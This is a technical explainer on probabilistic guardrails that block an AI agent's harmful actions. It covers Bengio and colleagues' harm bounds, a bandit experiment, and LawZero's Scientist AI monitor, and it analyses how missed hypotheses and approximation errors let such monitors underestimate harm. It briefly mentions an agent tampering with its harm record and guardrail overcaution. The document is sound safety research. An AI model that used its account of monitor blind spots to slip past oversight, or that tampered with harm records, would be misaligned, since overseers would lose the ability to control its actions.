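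General similarity doesn't ensure this. If 10 atoms out of 1,000 each move by 1 Å and the rest don't move, the RMSD is only 0.1 Å, even if those 10 atoms are an enzyme's active site. Koukos and Glykos therefore suggest calculating the RMSD only from the atoms that matter for the analysis. Grouping by peak or by meaning can mislead in the same way. One peak of the footbridge's posterior could include both safe and dangerous frequencies. A language model might classify "the valve opens at 80 degrees" and "the valve opens at 90 degrees" as equivalent, although the difference is crucial if the action heats the boiler to 85 degrees.

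For the footbridge, the engineers can sort the draws into two classes, a dangerous one with frequencies between 1.5 and 2 hertz and another with all other frequencies. None of the ten draws is in the dangerous class, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. But by the same reasoning as for test draws, ten independent draws show only that the dangerous class holds less than 26% of the posterior, with 95% confidence. If 10,000 independent draws had all missed it, the limit would be 0.03%.

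When the predicted harm is a matter of degree, the classes can be ranges of probability, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and above 10%. The analyst should choose the ranges before looking at the draws. The analyst also has to regroup the hypotheses for each new action, because two hypotheses can make similar predictions about one action and different predictions about another. Regrouping doesn't require running the sampler again, only calculating what each drawn hypothesis predicts for the new action.

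An analyst who only worries about underestimating the harm does not need classes. The analyst can instead bound the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses that predict more harm than the worst one drawn. If the n draws are independent and come from the posterior, the probability that this total exceeds u is at most (1 − u)<sup>n</sup>, whatever the shape of the posterior. After 10,000 draws, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the total is less than 0.03%, even if no two draws were alike.

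## Whether a bound on mass is enough for a cautious harm estimate

A guardrail has to turn what it knows about U into a decision about one action. Suppose the action would cause harm with probability 0.01 if A is true, 0.02 if B is true and 0.3 if C is true. Counting each hypothesis by its weight, the average over the found set is (6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.3)/9, or 0.044. The hypotheses outside the found set could predict anything from no harm to certain harm, so the average over the whole posterior lies between

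(1 − U) × 0.044 and (1 − U) × 0.044 + U

If U is 0.1, this range runs from 0.04 to 0.14. If U is 0.91, it runs from 0.004 to 0.914, which is almost uninformative. To show that the average is below 0.05, an analyst needs U to be below 0.006. Showing that a risk is below one in a million always requires U to be below one in a million, which takes about 3 million independent test draws with nothing new among them.

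An average can also obscure a high probability of harm under one hypothesis. If C is true, the probability of harm is 0.3, nearly seven times the average. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, without knowing which hypothesis is true.

### Limits on harm under the true hypothesis

The simplest result from Bengio and colleagues assumes that the observations are independent and that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. With enough data, the true hypothesis then becomes the most probable one and stays so. They multiply each hypothesis's posterior by the harm it predicts, and use the harm predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product. Once the true hypothesis is the most probable, this can't be an underestimate, because any other hypothesis with a larger product must predict more harm than the true one does.

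In the running example, the weights times the harms are 0.06 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.3 for C, so the estimate is the largest, 0.3. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and with less than that the estimate can be too low. If a true hypothesis has a weight of 0.2 and predicts harm with probability 1, its product is only 0.2, so the estimate would still be 0.3 although harm is certain.

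An AI agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are seldom independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues bound how far the data can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis. If the data come from that hypothesis, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

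This floor can't be much higher in general. Suppose the first observation has a probability of 5% under the true hypothesis and 100% under its rival, and the two assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases where that observation occurs, the true hypothesis's posterior drops to about a twentieth of its prior (if the prior was small) and stays there.

The floor leads directly to a weak limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the harm under the true hypothesis is at most

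largest value of (posterior × predicted harm) / (δ × prior of the truth)

In the running example with Z = 10, C has the largest product, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 for the truth, the limit is 0.03/(0.05 × 0.1) = 6. This limit is useless because no probability exceeds 1, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the division can produce such limits.

The stronger result uses the plausible set, which contains each hypothesis whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all likelier hypotheses. If α is less than δ times the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plausible set contains the truth at every time, because the truth's posterior stays above α and a combined posterior can't exceed 1. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm, for every action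 and at every time.

For the running example, the ratios are 6/6 for A, 2/8 for B and 1/9 for C.

| α | Plausible set | Cautious harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | A, B | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.3 |

The analyst doesn't need Z for this, because it cancels out of the ratios. The set also has at most 1/α members, since the nth-ranked hypothesis can hold at most 1/n of the combined posterior of the top n. But the estimate can jump by a factor of 15 when α changes from 0.2 to 0.1, and both values are too large for the guarantee here, which requires α below 0.005 with priors of 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

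### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these limits on a problem small enough for exact calculation. The problem is a bandit, in which an agent chooses among several arms that give random rewards. This bandit has ten arms, each with ten yes/no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten yes/no values determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average. The 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible lists are equally probable at the start.

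The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. An episode lasts up to 25 choices and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several thresholds for how much estimated harm to accept. One guardrail had an unfair advantage because it used the true list. It had almost no explosions when the threshold was low enough, but many when it accepted risks of up to 10% per choice. At a 10% risk each, 25 choices cause an explosion 93% of the time. The guardrail that used the posterior average had no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the one with the true list.

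With α close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. Values in between gave results similar to those of the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the independent-data theorem was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α, although the agent's changing behaviour violated the theorem's assumptions.

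Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes without a guardrail or explosions, in which the agent chose arms at random, and counted how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, but this bound is below zero, and so uninformative, once α is above about 0.001. The actual frequency was well above the bound for larger α. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, large values of α usually gave underestimates. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

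None of this tests the effect of missing hypotheses, because the program computed all 1,024 weights and U was always zero. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set, by sampling or with a trained network, is "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone". Leaving out a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.01% changes an average by at most about 0.0001, but it can change a maximum from 0.02 to 1.

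### How little mass the search can afford to miss

Bengio and colleagues prove their theorems for exact posteriors and don't say how large U may be. The limits below are new results derived from their definitions.

For the independent-data estimate, C has the largest product in the found set, 0.3. A hypothesis outside the found set has a weight of at most W and predicts harm of at most 1, so its product is at most W. C is therefore certain to have the largest product of all only if W is below 0.3, which means U is below 0.3/9.3, or 3.2%. If U is higher, an unfound hypothesis could raise or lower the estimate. One with a weight of 0.4 that predicts harm of 1 would raise it from 0.3 to 1. One with a weight of 30 that predicts harm of 0.011 would have a product of 0.33 and lower the estimate to 0.011.

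For the plausible set, let V′ be the total weight of the found hypotheses that are heavier than W. All of these rank above any unfound hypothesis. An unfound hypothesis of weight w can therefore be a member only if w is at least α(V′ + w). No member is missing if

W < αV′ / (1 − α)

With α = 0.01, W must be below 9/99, or 0.091, so U must be below 1%. With α = 0.005, U must be below 0.5%. The requirement is stricter when many light hypotheses make up much of the found set, because they add to V but not to V′.

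| Aim in the running example | Required U |
|---|---|
| Show that the average harm is below 0.05 | below 0.6% |
| Be certain that C has the largest product | below 3.2% |
| Miss no member of the plausible set, α = 0.01 | below 1% |
| Miss no member of the plausible set, α = 0.005 | below 0.5% |

Under these conditions, the estimate matches the one an exact calculation would give. For a valid upper limit on harm, it is enough that the found set contains the true hypothesis. Under the analyst's posterior, the set omits the true hypothesis with probability U, so the highest harm predicted by any hypothesis in the set is too low with probability at most U.

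Independent draws from the posterior do even better, because the previous section's limit on the probability of hypotheses worse than the worst one drawn holds even when U is close to 1. From the analyst's point of view, the chance that the truth is such a hypothesis is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.01% after 10,000 draws.

A bound on mass is enough for an analyst who trusts the prior and accepts an average over the hypotheses that might be true. Bengio and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, which holds separately for each possible truth with a large enough prior, including one that unlucky data have made look improbable. In the bandit problem with δ = 0.05, the posterior of the true list could fall to 0.05/1,024, or 0.005%. Ten thousand posterior draws would then miss it 61% of the time. The analyst can be sure that the found set includes every hypothesis with a posterior at or above this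 floor only if U is below 0.005%.

### What it costs to find every plausible hypothesis

At most 20,480 hypotheses can each have a posterior of 0.05/1,024 or more. To draw each of them at least once with 95% confidence, a sampler needs about 265,000 independent draws (20,480 × ln(20,480/0.05)). The bandit has only 1,024 hypotheses, so 203,000 draws are enough, but listing them all takes 1,024 evaluations.

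The analyst could also aim just to find the true hypothesis, whatever its posterior probability. The analyst doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but can calculate how many draws would include it with 95% confidence.

| Method | 1,024 equally probable hypotheses | Truth with a prior of 2<sup>−20</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior draws, to find everything at or above the floor | 265,000 | 416 million |
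| Posterior draws, to find the truth if it is at the floor | 61,000 | 63 million |
| Prior draws, to find the truth | 3,100 | 3.1 million |
| Listing every hypothesis with at least the truth's prior | 1,024 | 1.05 million at most |

Posterior draws are the least efficient option because they follow the data, and the guarantee has to cover cases where the data are misleading. Draws from the prior ignore the data, and they are usually easy to make independently, without a Markov chain that could get stuck. After drawing from the prior, the analyst computes the weights and applies the α test to the hypotheses drawn. If some heavier hypotheses are missing, the combined posterior looks too small, so the test can err only by keeping a hypothesis that it should have dropped. The resulting limit on harm holds with at least 90% confidence, allowing 5% for misleading data and 5% for unlucky draws,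 and it doesn't require an estimate of U.

This works only if the true theory has a substantial prior probability, because each halving of that probability doubles the number of draws needed. A common prior for very broad hypothesis spaces assigns a probability of about 2<sup>−b</sup> to a theory that takes b bits to describe. A true theory that takes 100 bits, less than a line of text, would then need about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> prior draws.

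Checking that U is below the floor takes at least as much computation as searching. In the bandit problem, the check requires about 61,000 test draws that produce no new hypothesis, or 36 billion draws with the Good–Turing margin, because that margin shrinks only as 1/√n.

### Searching directly for harmful hypotheses

Most posterior draws are hypotheses that predict little harm, so an analyst may prefer a sampler that favors hypotheses predicting more harm. Suppose the running example also includes a hypothesis E, with weight 0.05, under which the action is certain to cause harm. E passes the α test at 0.005, since 0.05/9.05 is 0.0055, and raises the cautious estimate from 0.3 to 1. The table compares how often a sampler would draw C and E under different targets if A, B, C and E were the only hypotheses.

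| What the sampler draws in proportion to | Draws of C | Draws of E |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (the posterior) | 11% | 0.6% |
| Weight × harm | 67% | 11% |
| (Weight × harm)² | 92% | 2.6% |
| √weight × harm | 52% | 39% |

Multiplying by the harm reduces the number of draws needed to find E with 95% confidence from about 540 to 26. The multiplication is a small change to a Metropolis chain, because Z still cancels and the chain computes only one more number for each hypothesis.

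Bengio and colleagues suggest using trained samplers with a low or annealed temperature for this search. Lowering the temperature means raising the target to a power above 1, which concentrates the draws on its highest point. Annealing starts with a flatter target and sharpens it gradually, so the search can move between regions before it settles on one.

A sharper target suits the independent-data estimate, which depends only on the largest product, but it can be counterproductive for the plausible set. In the table, squaring the product makes E four times rarer, because E's product is smaller than C's even though E predicts more harm. Flattening the weights while leaving the harm unchanged makes E more common. In a large space, though, mediocre hypotheses would again make up most of a flatter target, so the sampler would also need a minimum weight.

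When such a search finds E, the analyst doesn't have to trust the sampler, because anyone can compute E's weight, check its prediction and apply the α test. A search that finds nothing offers no comparable proof. It measures harm and weight only for the hypotheses it evaluates, so the hidden hypothesis H of the impossibility argument could also be the one that predicts disaster. A trained search also has the coverage problems of any trained sampler. The directed search can therefore raise a harm estimate, but it can't show that the estimate is high enough.

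The earlier test on simulated data can at least measure how often the search finds harmful hypotheses, if the analyst generates the data from such hypotheses. Suppose the search finds 97 out of 100, and the analyst initially gives a 2% probability that a plausible, more harmful hypothesis exists. If the search then finds none on the real data, that probability falls to about 0.06%. This assumes that a real harmful hypothesis would be as easy to find as the simulated ones.

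A proof still requires facts about the whole space, but only about the harmful hypotheses in it. With 0.7 of the prior uncovered and a likelihood cap of 60, U could be as high as 82%. But if the analyst can show that unfound hypotheses predicting harm above 0.3 have a total prior of at most 0.001, their total weight is at most 0.06 and their posterior at most 0.7%. The estimate of 0.3 would then be reasonably safe, even though the search might have missed most of the posterior.

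### Objections to the theorems

All of these theorems require the true hypothesis to be in the space with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text produced with language models, argues that nobody can check this independently, because confirming that the space contains an adequate model of the world would require already solving much of the safety problem that the guardrail is for. The source is weak, but Bengio and colleagues state the condition in their theorems, and the objection seems right for open-ended uses.

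Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback for independent data when the hypothesis space is wrong, so the draft goes too far in claiming that no approximate guarantee remains. In their fallback, the posterior often concentrates on the hypotheses that come closest to predicting the data as well as the truth does. But a hypothesis can predict past data well and still be wrong about a new danger. The posterior may also never settle. In their example, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. If an action is harmful under only one hypothesis, the average harm estimate swings too, while U stays at zero.

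A broader space is more likely to include the truth, but it also spreads the prior more thinly. α then has to be smaller, so the plausible set can have more members, and it is more likely that one of them wrongly predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, in which an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing its goal seem risky. The paper proves that the agent's own strategy won't trigger any given event that has a simple description before a mentor has done so, but it leaves computable approximations to future work.

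Some alarming hypotheses should stay in the plausible set because data can't rule them out. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a signal means "harm has occurred" (the harm hypothesis) with the hypothesis that it means "the system has recorded harm" (the recording hypothesis). While the recording works, both predict the same data, so their relative probability doesn't change. If the recording hypothesis started out 1,000 times as probable, a posterior sampler would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding the harm hypothesis. Yet the harm hypothesis may be the only one of the two that implies tampering with the record is harmful. A small enough α keeps both in the plausible set until the recording first fails, which could let a guardrail block the first attempt at tampering.

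### LawZero's 2026 design

LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, describes a system called Scientist AI in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The system would monitor other companies' frontier models and block harmful actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the safety argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to train a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers.

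Its guardrail uses the predictor's estimate of harm, which approximates a posterior average, rather than the maximum over a plausible set. The system withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold, where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability of harm p. This avoids the overcaution of a maximum, but missing hypotheses can still distort the result, especially when the estimated harm is low.

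Suppose the predictor puts the risk of harm at one in a million whether or not the answer is released, and the threshold is an increase of 1 in the log-odds. A missed hypothesis with a posterior of 0.1%, under which releasing the answer is certain to cause harm, would raise the risk to about one in a thousand and the log-odds by 6.9. U would have to be below about 1.7 in a million to rule out a missed hypothesis of this kind raising the log-odds past the threshold.

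Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that the predictor converges to the posterior as training continues, meaning that large errors become rare among the questions people ask. They acknowledge that a predictor with finite training can still be overconfident on rare questions. To address this, they propose using a safety margin that reflects the approximation error and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. But the size of the margin depends on how wrong the predictor might be, and they leave an explicit estimator of that error to future work. An unexplored hypothesis is hard to allow for in such a margin because it may leave no visible sign of uncertainty.

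The design includes an "Explainer", which proposes small sets of statements that might account for the data, and the system averages its predictions over several such sets. If a dangerous explanation had a posterior probability of 1% and the Explainer proposed 50 sets in proportion to the posterior, there would be a 61% chance that none of them included it.

Their main theorem concerns a different risk, that training might by chance produce a dangerous predictor. It bounds this probability by the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, times the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm usually takes many wrong safety judgements that fit together. In their example of a mental-health chatbot, serious harm takes 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If each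 judgement had an independent 0.01 probability of being wrong, the probability that all 10,000 were wrong would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They note that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

A missed hypothesis could produce all 10,000 errors at once, without any deception. If the chatbot's advice is harmful only under H, a predictor that leaves out H will underestimate the harm every time. If one predictor in a thousand leaves out H, the probability of all 10,000 errors occurring together is one in a thousand. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues count ordinary approximation error among the possible causes of a coordinated failure, and they concede that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors behind them barely affect the training loss. Omitting an improbable hypothesis could easily be such an error. Their requirement that training include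 enough questions about safety should help, but only if something in the training process brings up H.

They propose testing the rarity claim by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, and note that such tests can refute the claim but can't certify it. LawZero likewise says that the case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a change to the guardrail that would make use of a bound on U. The guardrail would replace its single harm estimate with a range and use the upper end to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. In the running example, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 and a single estimate of 0.044 would allow the action. If the analyst knows only that U is at most 0.1, the average could be as high as 0.14, so the guardrail would defer the decision until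 a longer search or a human reviewer settles it.
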